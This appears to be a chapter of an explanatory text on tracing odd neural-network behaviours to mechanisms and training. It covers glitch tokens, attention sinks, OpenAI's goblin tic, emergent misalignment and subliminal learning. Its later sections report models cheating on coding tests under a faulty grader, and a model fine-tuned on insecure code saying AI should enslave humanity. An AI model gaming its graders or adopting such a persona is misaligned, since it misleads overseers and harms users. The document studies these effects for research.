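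Buckner connects this with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald that anyone has examined is green. It is also "grue", a word Goodman made up for things that are green if examined before a certain date and otherwise blue. Both patterns fit the evidence equally well, so we need some reason to project "green" into the future rather than "grue". The same question arises for a network's faint patterns, which fit the data but mean nothing to us. Some may be real features of the world that humans cannot perceive, and future science may depend on them. Others may be artefacts, which scientists usually treat as obstacles but can exploit once they know how the artefacts arise. Astronomers, for example, use the shift in the colour of a galaxy's light to work out how fast the galaxy is receding, although the shift is not a property of the stars that emitted the light. Buckner suggests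 that researchers need a theory of the artefacts of deep learning to tell the two kinds of pattern apart.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes a cause inside the network. Networks can represent more features than they have units by letting the features overlap, which is called superposition. Suppose that each of 100 unrelated features overlaps with "cat" by 0.1. Changing each of them by only 0.1 can then add 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 to the network's measure of "cat", though no single change would be noticeable. In small artificial networks, reducing superposition made the network harder to fool, and training it to resist adversarial examples reduced superposition. The researchers tested only the second effect in a standard image classifier, so it is less certain that superposition causes the errors of real networks. Superposition could also account for transfer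 if networks trained on similar data overlap the same features.

### Predicting shares of networks

Adversarial transfer is an extreme case, in which an error that seemed peculiar to one network turns out to be common to many. Most of the behaviours in the retraining experiments appear in some networks but not others. The share of networks that show a behaviour can be predictable even if nobody can say which ones will.

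Jordan gives the clearest example. He starts from an earlier finding by Jiang and colleagues that trained networks are roughly calibrated as a group, so that if 30% of networks call certain images cats, about 30% of those images really are cats. Suppose there are only two classes, and a share q of networks assigns an image to the first. The image belongs to the first class with probability q, in which case a share 1 − q of the networks is wrong. Otherwise a share q is wrong. The expected error rate is therefore 2q(1 − q). The variance from network to network is q(1 − q), exactly half as much. If errors on n test images are independent, the variance of the test score is then

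error rate / (2n).

For a network with a 5% error rate on 10,000 images, the formula predicts a standard deviation between seeds of about 0.16 percentage points. Jordan tested the formula on 511 two-class tasks, and it accounted for 99.6% of the differences in spread between them. A developer can therefore train one network and estimate how much the scores would vary if it were retrained.

Some behaviours split networks into distinct groups instead of spreading them around an average. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, used this to reinterpret "emergent" abilities, which seem to appear suddenly when models reach a certain size. Some researchers think that larger models cross a real threshold. Others think the jump comes from all-or-nothing scoring, and that a finer measure would show steady progress. Zhao and colleagues argue that the jumps are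 real for individual networks, but that the probability of success changes gradually as models get larger.

Zhao and colleagues trained small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 seeds for each network size. At many sizes, the networks formed one cluster that mostly failed and another that mostly succeeded. The share in the successful cluster rose gradually with size. If that share rises from 40% to 60% between one size and the next, the most common result changes from failure to success. A researcher who trains one network of each size may well see a sudden breakthrough, although the probability of success has risen by only 20 points. The two clusters remained when the team replaced all-or-nothing scoring with a continuous measure of loss. There was also a real threshold, since no single-layer network could do the task, but successful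 networks appeared well before success became the usual outcome.

In another experiment, networks learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted both the English rule, which moves the main auxiliary verb, and a simpler rule based on word order. Test sentences such as "The bird that can sing is hungry" distinguish the two, because the word-order rule moves "can" instead of "is". With the same training data, most networks with three layers used the English rule about 70% of the time. Most networks with six layers used it every time, but a few never did. The larger networks were individually more consistent but differed more sharply from one another.

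Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues instead took already trained Qwen2.5 models, replaced the weights in the final attention layer and the output layer with random ones, and continued training with 80 different seeds. When 10% of the new training data consisted of multiple-choice exam questions, the versions with half a billion weights split into two clusters. One scored near 0% because it did not produce answers in the required format. The other scored at least about 25%, the level of guessing. All 80 versions with 1.5 billion weights scored around that level or above. Clustering is therefore not limited to toy tasks, but these clusters differed mostly in whether the models had learned the format, and retraining two layers from random weights is not the same as training a whole model from scratch.

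The distribution of overall training loss across the 80 seeds had a single smooth peak, so a developer watching only the loss could not have known that some of the models had failed to learn the format.

Predicting the outcome of a particular run is much harder. In 2021, Summers and Dinneen found that changing a single bit in the initial weights led to about as much variation as changing the seed. Jordan confirmed this, though the effect depended on how long training lasted. If such small differences can matter, training the network may be the only way to find out which quirks its starting weights will lead to.

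Monitoring a run during training could still give warning of an outlier. van der Wal and colleagues summarised each network's weights at regular intervals with statistics such as their average size, and used a statistical model to divide training into five stages. Most runs passed through the stages in order. The two outliers among the largest networks entered one stage too early and later fell back to a previous one, departing from the usual order long before their test scores dropped. The time spent in each stage accounted for 99% of the variation in final accuracy among the ten largest networks, but a formula with several adjustable numbers can easily fit ten networks, and most of the variation came from the two outliers. Among the ten networks of the next size down, which had no outliers, the same method accounted for only 3%.

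Stages learned from smaller networks also worked on the largest ones, except those learned from the very smallest, so cheap runs can help identify failures in expensive ones. But a reliable prediction needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, by which time the developer has paid for most of the run. Estimating the share of networks that will have a behaviour avoids this problem but requires many networks, and Zhao and colleagues used at least 80 for each setting. Developers of the largest models can rarely train even a second one, and a share measured on small models may not hold for large ones, since it changed with size in these experiments.

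## Explaining an oddity from the network's internal mechanism

A researcher can look for an oddity's mechanism inside a single network, whereas estimating how many networks will share the oddity takes many training runs. A trained network's parts stay together, unlike those of Glennan's ephemeral mechanisms, so researchers can trigger the behaviour repeatedly and change one part at a time.

### The parts and the tests

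Most language models are transformers. A transformer stores an embedding, which is a long list of numbers, for every token in its vocabulary. It looks up the embedding of each token in the prompt, and every layer then adds to the numbers in that list. The running total for a token is its hidden state. After the last layer, the model compares the final hidden state with an output embedding for each token in the vocabulary to produce the scores that the sampling program converts into probabilities.

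Each layer contains attention heads and neurons. Attention heads move information between tokens. For the token at position i, a head computes a weight αᵢⱼ for every position j up to and including i. It then outputs

the sum of αᵢⱼ · vⱼ over these positions,

where vⱼ is a list of numbers, called a value, that the head computes from the hidden state at position j. The weights add up to 1, so the output is a weighted average of the values. Neurons work on one token at a time. A neuron becomes active when the hidden state contains a certain pattern, and then adds its own fixed list of numbers, scaled by its activity, to the hidden state. A circuit is a group of heads and neurons that together carry out some task.

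Researchers test what a part of the network does by changing its activity while the network runs. In ablation, they remove the part's contribution, usually by setting its activity to zero, as we did with h in the toy network. In patching, they replace its activity with the activity it had on a different input. In steering, they increase or decrease its activity. Suppose again that a network switches to French after a certain surname. If patching one head with its activity from a prompt without the surname makes the network return to English, the switch depends on that head's output.

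That result still doesn't establish what the head does. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use an example from neuroscience to warn that an intervention on one part can also disrupt others. Suddenly silencing one region of a zebra finch's brain stops its song because it also disrupts other circuits, whereas finches with permanent damage to the same region recover their song. Hu and colleagues recommend stating what operation a part performs, then working out what an intervention should change and what it should leave alone.

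Researchers build an explanation of a single oddity to fit that case, so it should also predict cases they had not seen. Finally, it should be more accurate than rival explanations on some point where their predictions differ.

### Tokens that training left out

A program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens before a language model processes it. Developers usually build the tokenizer's vocabulary separately, from a smaller dataset than the model's training data. The usual method repeatedly merges the neighbouring pieces of text that occur together most often. Any string common enough in that smaller dataset becomes a token, even somebody's username.

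In early 2023, Rumbelow and Watkins were sorting the token embeddings of OpenAI's GPT models into clusters of related words. They noticed that the same few tokens, such as " SolidGoldMagikarp", kept appearing near the centres of clusters where they mostly did not belong. When Rumbelow and Watkins asked ChatGPT to repeat that token, it answered "distribute". A GPT-3 model responded to similar requests with evasions, insults, the sentence "You are a banana" or the spelling of unrelated words.

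Rumbelow and Watkins then asked the GPT-3 model to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary, and it failed on a few thousand. ChatGPT could repeat all but 374 of those. They judged 133 of the 374 to be truly weird. The other 241 were mostly fragments of familiar words that ChatGPT completed, such as "ysics", which it turned into "physics".

*solidgoldmagikarp plus prompt generation* tentatively attributes the weird tokens to web pages that were in the tokenizer's data but not in the model's training data. Readers who commented on the post found several of the strings among the usernames of a forum whose members count upwards, one number per comment. They guessed that developers had later filtered out comments containing only a number. Another reader suggested "hubness", the tendency of a few points in a high-dimensional space to be the nearest neighbours of many others. Hubness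 might explain why the same tokens kept appearing in the clusters, but not, by itself, why the models couldn't repeat them.

In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) used the missing-data explanation to predict these "glitch tokens" from the weights. In most models, a training step changes a token's input embedding only if the token appears in that batch, except that many developers also shrink all the weights slightly. The embedding of a token that almost never appears therefore keeps its small starting size or shrinks towards zero, so a developer can find such tokens by looking for short embeddings.

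Some models use the same embeddings for input and output, and for these Land and Bartolo needed another sign. Training lowers the scores of tokens that are never the right answer, which pushes their output embeddings in a similar direction. Land and Bartolo averaged the embeddings of some tokens that they knew were unused to get a reference, u. For every other embedding e, they calculated

1 − (e · u) / (|e| |u|),

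which is close to 0 if e points in the same direction as u.

They then tested the most suspicious 2% of each vocabulary with prompts that make a model very likely to repeat an ordinary token. They counted a token as confirmed if its probability stayed below 1% on every prompt. This typically confirmed 5–50% of the candidates, or 0.1–1% of the whole vocabulary, but the rate varied widely.

| Model | Source of the vocabulary | Candidates tested | Confirmed |
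|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | its own | 999 | 67 (7%) |
| GPT-J 6B | GPT-2 | 999 | 200 (20%) |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | its own | 993 | 10 (1%) |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | GPT-NeoX | 993 | 178 (18%) |
| Llama 3 8B | OpenAI's, extended | 2,540 | 556 (22%) |
| Qwen1.5 32B | OpenAI's, extended | 2,966 | 2,450 (83%) |

Comparing GPT-NeoX with OLMo gives strong evidence for the missing-data explanation. GPT-NeoX's developers built its vocabulary from the dataset they trained it on. OLMo's developers reused that vocabulary but trained on different data, and OLMo has many more glitch tokens. The two models also differ in other ways, so this is not a controlled experiment. But OLMo's training data is public, so Land and Bartolo could check the explanation directly. They found that their measures closely tracked how often each token had appeared in training, from the rarest tokens to the most common.

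Land and Bartolo also ran the confirmation test on all 49,575 of OLMo's testable tokens. It confirmed 191, and more than nine in ten of these were among the 2% they had picked out using the weights. Tokenizers were useful for making predictions even about models whose weights are secret. All the OpenAI models older than GPT-4o failed on many of the tokens that Land and Bartolo had identified in open models with the same vocabulary.

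Glitch tokens are rare across inputs but not idiosyncratic, because models that share a tokenizer share many of them. The explanation predicts which tokens will cause trouble, but not how a model will respond to them. Like the theory of made-up birthdays, it doesn't explain the content of the error, so we still don't know why ChatGPT answered "distribute".

### Losing track of a repeated word

A language model asked to repeat a single word many times often drifts into unrelated text. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) traced this failure to the "attention sink", the unusually large share of attention that heads give to the first token of a text, whatever that token is.

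Researchers disagree about what the sink is for. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes two views. One is that a head's attention weights must add up to 1, so the head puts its attention on the first token when no token is relevant. The other is that the first token holds information that the model will use later. The paper also recounts an experiment showing that models depend on the sink. When a program dropped the first few tokens from memory to save space, the model's predictions became drastically worse, and keeping just four of those tokens fixed the problem.

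Yona and colleagues worked out, mostly in Llama 2, how the sink forms. Heads in the first layer give most of their weight to tokens other than the one they are processing. Since heads cannot draw on later tokens, the first token can attend only to itself, so the head outputs that token's own value instead of a mixture. One or two "sink neurons" in an early layer activate when they receive this unmixed pattern and add very large numbers to the hidden state. Heads in later layers then give most of their attention to the enlarged hidden state.

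A long run of one word produces the same pattern. If all the values equal v, every weighted average of them is also v, so the output looks unmixed. The instruction before the run contributes other values, but its influence shrinks as the run gets longer. If a head spread its attention evenly, a ten-token instruction would get 10% of it after 90 repetitions and 1% after 990. Yona and colleagues proved that the hidden state of the last repeated token approaches that of the same token standing alone. The sink neurons then also become active for the repeated tokens, which draw attention that should have gone elsewhere. This took about 450 repetitions in LLaMA 1, 1,000 in Llama 2 and 4,000 in a version of Llama 3.

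In all four models that Yona and colleagues examined, ablating the sink neurons sharply reduced the oversized hidden states of both the first token and the repeated tokens. This is good evidence that the same neurons are responsible for both. To repair the failure without losing the normal sink, they recorded a sink neuron's activity on the second token of the text, where it is normally inactive, and set it to that level at every later position. Only the first token could then become a sink. In their examples, the repaired models no longer drifted into unrelated text, and scores on five standard tests changed by less than two percentage points in each of three models. They did not measure how often the repair works.

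The explanation also predicted failures without repetition. In Llama 2, a single head in the first layer can distinguish the first token from the rest, but which head does this depends on the token. Yona and colleagues therefore expected different tokens handled by the same head to disrupt it much as repeated tokens do. Pairs of such tokens did produce hidden states almost as large as those of a normal first token. The prediction therefore held for the model's hidden states, but they did not measure how often these inputs also cause faulty output.

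Another group has since tested part of the mechanism in five models. In *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026) forced the 16th token of a text to give all its attention to itself. The share of heads that treated this token as a sink rose from under 1% to 84% in Llama 2, but only from 4% to 15% in a Mistral model. The group also tested a rival explanation, that models recognise the first token from the code that marks each token's position. When they changed the part of this code that other tokens use to attend to the first one, the sink hardly weakened in any of the models.

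They also found that runs of identical tokens produced activity like that of a first token, and that this activity subsided after a different token. The effect was weaker and less consistent in Mistral and Pythia, and the experiments did not test whether the models' output went wrong.

The explanation is incomplete even for Llama 2, in which repeating some words, such as "dust", never creates a sink. The same mechanism probably does not explain why language models are bad at counting repeated words. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) tested this in five models by measuring how evenly they spread their attention over the words. The results were nearly identical for a version of the task that the models failed and one that they passed.

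Some newer models have a gate that lets an attention head output nothing, which removes one reason to have an attention sink. If Yona and colleagues are right, models without sinks should be less likely to fail when asked to keep repeating a word.

### Tracing a single answer

Researchers could study glitch tokens and repeated words by repeatedly triggering the same failure with different inputs. They can use attribution graphs to investigate one answer to one prompt. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied these graphs to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*.

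Most neurons are hard to interpret because they become active for several unrelated reasons. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained 30 million "features" to replace the model's neurons. Only a few features are active at a time, and many have a recognisable meaning, such as "Texas". For a given prompt, a program calculates how strongly each active feature affects the others and the output. An attribution graph shows the most important of these effects, and researchers then group features with related meanings by hand.

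For one prompt, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to produce "Austin". The "Dallas" features also connected directly to "Austin", so the model used both two-step reasoning and a shortcut.

A graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues checked it by intervening in the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but had little effect on the features for naming a capital, and the model named the capitals of other states. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from another prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". This is a demanding test because the explanation predicted a specific new answer, not just the loss of the old one.

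The method can also help explain errors. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for being unable to answer a question are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. When asked about a researcher's papers, the model made up an answer even though it could not name a real paper. Lindsey and colleagues found some evidence that it did so because the researcher's name was familiar enough to suppress the default features. The theory of singletons predicts how often a model will lack a fact, and this mechanism suggests why it may answer anyway.

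Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The replacement model doesn't reproduce the original exactly, and the graph includes the discrepancies as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret. The replacement model also copies the original's attention weights without explaining them, so an attribution graph would be a poor tool for finding the cause of the repeated-word failure, which begins in the attention heads.

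### How far to trust these explanations

Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that the quarter of prompts that worked is also a biased sample, because they chose cases in which they had found something interesting. They reply that each case is an existence proof, and that they labelled and grouped the features before seeing the results of the interventions. This is a reasonable defence of the claim that a mechanism operates on a particular prompt, but it doesn't show how common that mechanism is, or whether the method would work on a strange answer that a developer needed to explain.

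Another criticism is that the parts in an explanation may not be the only possible ones. Hu and colleagues cite findings that hidden states can be divided into features in more than one way, and that separately trained feature-finding tools can produce different features, so the tools can be idiosyncratic too. In reply, they cite evidence that the groups of directions covered by the features are more stable than the features themselves, and that a circuit's overall algorithm can stay similar across training and model sizes even when different heads carry it out. This reply works better for common skills than for a quirk of one network.

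Some apparent features may also be illusions. Hu and colleagues note that pictures of what a part of a network responds to can look convincing but have little to do with how the network reaches its output. Researchers can also often read information from a hidden state even though the network never uses it. They usually check for these problems by intervening on the network, but interventions can mislead too. Patching can give different results depending on how researchers alter the input and measure the effect. After an ablation, later parts of the network may partly compensate, to a degree that varies with the input, so a head that seems unnecessary may normally be important.

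Researchers can guard against these problems by combining interventions for which rival explanations predict different results, as Kiya and colleagues did when they altered the position code and the attention separately. Ruling out mechanisms that nobody has thought of is much harder. Researchers have come close to complete explanations only for very small networks. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method would quite likely miss a dangerous mechanism in a commercial model, so a search that finds nothing is only weak evidence that the model is safe.

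## Tracing an odd habit back to its training

Describing the mechanism behind an odd answer explains how the network produces it, but not why the network learned that mechanism. To find out why, researchers have to study the training itself, as OpenAI did in early 2026 when it tried to work out why its models kept mentioning goblins.

### The goblin investigation

After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and the company started checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for them to be included. OpenAI found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. This correlation in time doesn't show what caused the increases, because a new model differs from the old one in many ways and people may also have been asking it about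 different things.

Mentions of the creatures became more common again with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI looked at which users were getting them. At the time, ChatGPT offered a "Nerdy" personality, with a system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before the conversation) telling it to be a playful mentor and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI reasoned that if the habit came from a general internet fashion, the mentions would have been spread more evenly. But this is still only a correlation. People who choose a nerdy assistant may talk more about fantasy games, and the prompt itself encourages whimsical language.

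In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers to a task, a reward signal scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more probable. OpenAI then used Codex, its coding tool, to compare answers to the same task with and without the creature words. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score the answers with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. Since the answers compared were to the same task, this difference can't be explained by creature words appearing more often in tasks that earn high scores.

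However, answers that mention goblins are probably more playful in other ways too, and the reward was meant to favour playfulness. OpenAI could test whether the word itself raises the score by replacing "goblin" with a duller word in otherwise identical answers and scoring them again. If the reward favours playfulness in general and a developer only stops it from favouring goblins, the model may develop a different tic.

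The Nerdy reward applied only to answers with the Nerdy prompt, so it did not explain the goblins in other answers. OpenAI tracked how often goblins were mentioned during training, with and without the prompt, and found that both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. A general increase in the word's score would have this effect. Adding a constant c to a token's score multiplies its probability by about exp(c) when that probability is small, so a c of 0.7 roughly doubles it, whether from 1% to 2% or from 0.01% to 0.02%. OpenAI infers that the habit transferred from the Nerdy training to everything else. The evidence fits that, but it is again a correlation, and another reward or new data could have raised both rates.

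OpenAI also suggests that later training amplified the habit through a feedback loop. Developers reuse some of a model's own answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate them. If the rewarded answers contain goblins, the examples will too, and the next model will mention goblins more readily. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate. The data therefore contained the kind of examples that could sustain such a loop, but the search could not measure how much effect the loop had.

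### What would settle the cause

None of OpenAI's later interventions was a clean test of what caused the habit. In mid-March it retired the Nerdy personality, and mentions by GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. This changed how people used the model without changing its training. If one personality produces two-thirds of the mentions, removing it will remove most of them whatever started the habit. For Codex, OpenAI added a line to the model's instructions, which could suppress the habit but not reveal where it came from. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* gives the wording, which bans talk of goblins, pigeons and all other creatures unless they are clearly relevant.

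The changes to training were more relevant. OpenAI removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins even more than GPT-5.4 did, so the habit no longer needed the Nerdy prompt. The feedback loop would produce this result, but so would a cause unrelated to the Nerdy reward. OpenAI's post gives no figures for a model trained entirely after the two changes. Even if such a model never mentioned goblins, we would not know which change had worked, because OpenAI made both together.

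A better test would start several training runs from the same partly trained model. The runs would cover all four combinations of training with or without the Nerdy reward and fine-tuning on data with creatures left in or filtered out, with several seeds for each. The researchers would then count goblins in answers to the same ordinary prompts, without the Nerdy prompt. If OpenAI is right, the reward should increase mentions even when the data are filtered, and increase them further when they are not. If mentions rise equally in all four groups, something other than the reward or the creatures in the fine-tuning data is causing the rise.

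The reward may also have amplified a habit that already existed. Ace Linguist (2026), a blogger, found the words "goblin" and "gremlin" in old chats going back to GPT-4o, and noted that users of the social network Tumblr often call themselves goblins. One person's chats are weak evidence, but OpenAI also acknowledges that the pattern may have started before GPT-5.1. The model must have written "goblin" at least occasionally before the word was rewarded, because reinforcement learning can only reward words that the model produces.

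People outside OpenAI could study only the models' outputs. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes giving several GPT models four short prompts, ten times each. Asked for a creature beginning with G, GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" every time, and it did not mention goblins in any of its ten answers about fantasy and adventure. The post presents this as evidence that the habit was not a by-product of training on human preferences. But ten answers without a goblin are consistent with a model mentioning goblins up to 26% of the time. The prompts also asked about creatures or fantasy directly, whereas the habit was to use creatures as metaphors.

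The same post quotes some rival guesses. One was that a few human raters had liked goblin imagery and training had exaggerated their preference. Another was that goblins gave the model a safe way to think about cheating on its rewards. The first was fairly close to OpenAI's explanation, but nobody without access to the rewards could have known it was the better guess.

### A goblin habit made on purpose

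Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, gave small open models a goblin habit deliberately, which let them vary one thing at a time. They fine-tuned the models on answers that always included the word "goblin", with the same system prompt before every example. They did this with 15 different system prompts, two models and three other behaviours (flattery, short reasoning and cheating on coding tests), which made 120 fine-tuned models. For each one, they measured the narrowness of the habit:

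narrowness = rate with the training prompt − average rate with other prompts.

A Llama model trained with the prompt "You are a helpful assistant" mentioned goblins in 60.1% of its answers with that prompt and 50.5% with other prompts. The gap was only 9.6 percentage points, so the habit had spread to other prompts almost in full. After training with a "playful mentor" prompt, which sounds much like OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, the gap was 61.9 points, so the habit was mostly limited to the training prompt.

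This seems to conflict with OpenAI's account, in which a habit from a playful personality spread to ordinary conversations. It doesn't refute that account, because the team's models were much smaller than OpenAI's and learned from examples instead of rewards. Another of the team's results makes the feedback loop more plausible. When a model had already learned to mention goblins under its default prompt, the habit spread widely after further goblin training under other prompts, with an average narrowness of 4.8 points instead of 63.5. Fine-tuning on recycled goblin answers would be prior training of this kind if the answers appeared without the Nerdy prompt.

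Behaviour learned from rewards can also spread without any recycling. Zhao, Wu and colleagues trained a model with reinforcement learning on programming problems, using a faulty grader that gave cheating answers full marks. The model cheated in 49.8% of its answers with the training prompt, and in 53.6% when instructed not to cheat. They then repeated the training with a penalty for any change in the model's behaviour under its default prompt. Cheating fell to 0.2% or less with every prompt, and the model kept most of its gains in accuracy. Since only the penalty differed, this comparison is much stronger causal evidence than any single step in the goblin investigation.

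### Insecure code and harmful answers

Jan Betley and colleagues reported a more worrying side effect in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. The resulting model also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, and sometimes said that AI should enslave humanity. It gave harmful answers about 20% of the time to eight questions that the team had selected, and about 6% of the time to a larger set fixed in advance. The original GPT-4o almost never did. They called the effect emergent misalignment.

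The controls make the experiment informative. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the effect did not appear when the training code was secure, or when the assistant wrote the same flawed code but the user had asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as a class on security. The flawed code therefore caused the harmful answers only when the context made supplying it look malicious or at least careless. OpenAI had no such comparison for its goblins, because it never trained two models that differed only in the suspected cause.

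Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI later looked for the mechanism inside the models. They divided the models' hidden states into features, much as Lindsey and colleagues did for Claude, and looked for features that became more active after the fine-tuning. The most important, which they called a "toxic persona", is normally active on text such as quotations from villains. Increasing its activity made the original model give harmful answers, and decreasing it made the fine-tuned model give fewer. On this account, training on insecure code strengthened a character the model could already imitate, rather than teaching it many separate bad opinions.

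The subtitle of *Re-Emergent Misalignment* instead describes narrow fine-tuning as eroding a model's safety training. The two descriptions may be compatible, since safety training could work partly by keeping such characters inactive. Either would explain why the side effect is so broad, but neither explains why the rate on the selected questions was 20% rather than 2% or 90%.

### Traits that pass through numbers

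Insecure code is a plausible source of bad behaviour, but in subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, the training examples seem unrelated to the trait the model picks up. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains more than numbers and separators, and fine-tune a "student" on the rest. The student starts as a copy of the same model and never sees the instruction about cats. When asked for its favourite animal, the student may still say "cat" far more often than it did before fine-tuning.

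Cloud and colleagues found that the trait generally did not pass between models with different starting weights. They also proved a theorem that helps to explain this. Suppose both networks start from the same weights, and a small training step then moves the teacher's weights by Δ. On any input, the teacher's output now differs from the student's by about JΔ, where J is a matrix of how much each output changes with each weight. If the student takes one small step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the learning rate. To compare the directions of the two movements, we multiply them together:

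Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η|JΔ|².

This product can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the inputs are about. If the teacher's step reduced its loss on text in praise of owls, for example, the student's step will also reduce that loss or leave it unchanged. If the student had started from different weights, its outputs would depend on its weights in a different way, and the product could be negative.

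Cloud and colleagues illustrated the theorem with small networks that classify handwritten digits. They trained a student on images of random noise to imitate extra outputs of the teacher that did not stand for digits. The student learned to recognise more than half of the digits, but a student with different initial weights did not.

The theorem guarantees only the direction of a single small training step, so it cannot predict whether a trait will be strong enough to notice. The effect is fragile in open models. Nief and colleagues mostly trained LoRA adapters, whose size depends on a setting called the rank, and left the model's original weights unchanged. Their Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After learning from a teacher model that favoured wolves, it mentioned them in 1.0% of answers at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 22.0% at rank 256. The effect disappeared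 when the team trained all the weights, and it usually weakened or disappeared when the test used a different system prompt from training.

They also found that switching on the added weights only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt recovered most of the effect for cats and eagles, and that switching them on everywhere except at that word removed it.

I think the paper's title is too strong. The digit classifiers did not use LoRA, and the strongest results for language models came from OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose methods are secret. The failure with full fine-tuning also does not contradict the theorem, which does not directly apply to the teachers in these experiments because they got their trait from a prompt and their weights had not moved.

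Chance also plays a part. Nief and colleagues report that the seed used to generate the numbers mattered much more than the seed used to train the student. They also cite Simon Schrodi and colleagues, who found that a few "divergent" tokens, where the teacher and the student would predict different digits, transmit the trait. When Schrodi and colleagues excluded those tokens from training, the effect disappeared. Whether a student develops a preference for wolves may therefore depend on which numbers its teacher happened to generate. Searching the data for the word "wolf", as OpenAI searched for "goblin", would find nothing.

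### Estimating the effect of one example

A more general way to find the examples behind a habit is to retrain the network without candidate examples and see whether the habit goes away. Feldman and Zhang's memorisation scores are computed this way for small networks, but retraining a large one like this would take far too much compute. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining.

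Suppose that training has found the weights θ with the lowest possible average loss on n examples. If we give one example, z, a little extra importance ε, the best weights shift slightly. The influence function is the rate of that shift:

dθ/dε = −H⁻¹∇ℓ(z).

Here ∇ℓ(z) is the gradient of the loss on z, the direction in which that loss rises fastest. H is a matrix describing how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. Removing z is the same as setting ε to −1/n. To estimate the effect on an output, such as the log-probability of "goblin" after a certain prompt, we multiply the shift in the weights by the gradient of that output.

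The simplest case is a model with a single weight, θ, which it uses as its guess for every number in a list. If the loss on each number z is ½(θ − z)², the best θ is the mean. For the list 1, 2, 3, 10, the mean is 4. H is 1, and the gradient for the number 10 is 4 − 10 = −6. The influence function therefore predicts that removing the 10 will change θ by −6/4 = −1.5. The mean actually falls to 2, a change of −2. The prediction is too small because it extrapolates from a tiny change in the number's importance to its complete removal. In a list of thousands of ordinary numbers, the error would be negligible. But the examples behind an odd habit may have unusually large effects, and this kind of extrapolation is least accurate for those.

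The method is harder to apply to real networks, because training normally stops before it reaches the lowest possible loss, and H has as many rows and columns as the network has weights. In 2023, Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic used an approximation of H to apply the method to language models with up to 52 billion weights. But Juhan Bae and colleagues had argued in 2022 that, for neural networks, influence functions roughly estimate how the finished network would change if we adjusted it to do without the example while keeping it close to its present state, rather than the result of retraining. A high score is therefore good evidence that this network is sensitive to the example, but not that a network trained from scratch without it would lack the habit.

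Researchers check such estimates by retraining networks on many random subsets of the data and comparing the predicted outputs with the real ones. For large networks, the predictions of older methods usually correlated only weakly with the real outputs. In 2025, Andrew Ilyas and Logan Engstrom introduced a method called MAGIC, whose predictions matched actual retraining almost perfectly in their tests. It fixes the random seed and the order of the data, then calculates how a small change in an example's importance would carry through every step of the run. This makes it well suited to idiosyncratic behaviour, because it predicts what the same run would have produced with slightly different data. The tests used fairly small models and removed only a small part of the data, so it is not yet known how well the method works for commercial systems.

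None of these methods would have been easy to use on the goblin habit. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own answers, which change as soon as the reward does, so there is no fixed set of examples to remove. And if thousands of fine-tuning examples mention goblins, removing any one of them will have almost no effect, even if together they cause the habit. Adding up these small effects does not always give the effect of removing the whole group.

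### Predicting a side effect before training

In all these cases, the search for a cause began only after someone had noticed the behaviour. OpenAI checked for goblins because one researcher had happened to see a few, and Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment by accident. An investigator who then looks at enough possible causes will find one that fits, even if it isn't the real cause. If we compare a word's frequency with 100 unrelated reward signals, about five of them will seem related to it by chance at the usual 5% threshold.

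An explanation is more convincing if it also predicts something the investigators did not use to reach it. OpenAI was well placed to test its explanation this way, because it identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics after it found the reward. If the Nerdy reward also scored answers with raccoons higher, that would support the explanation. The post reports this comparison only for goblins and gremlins.

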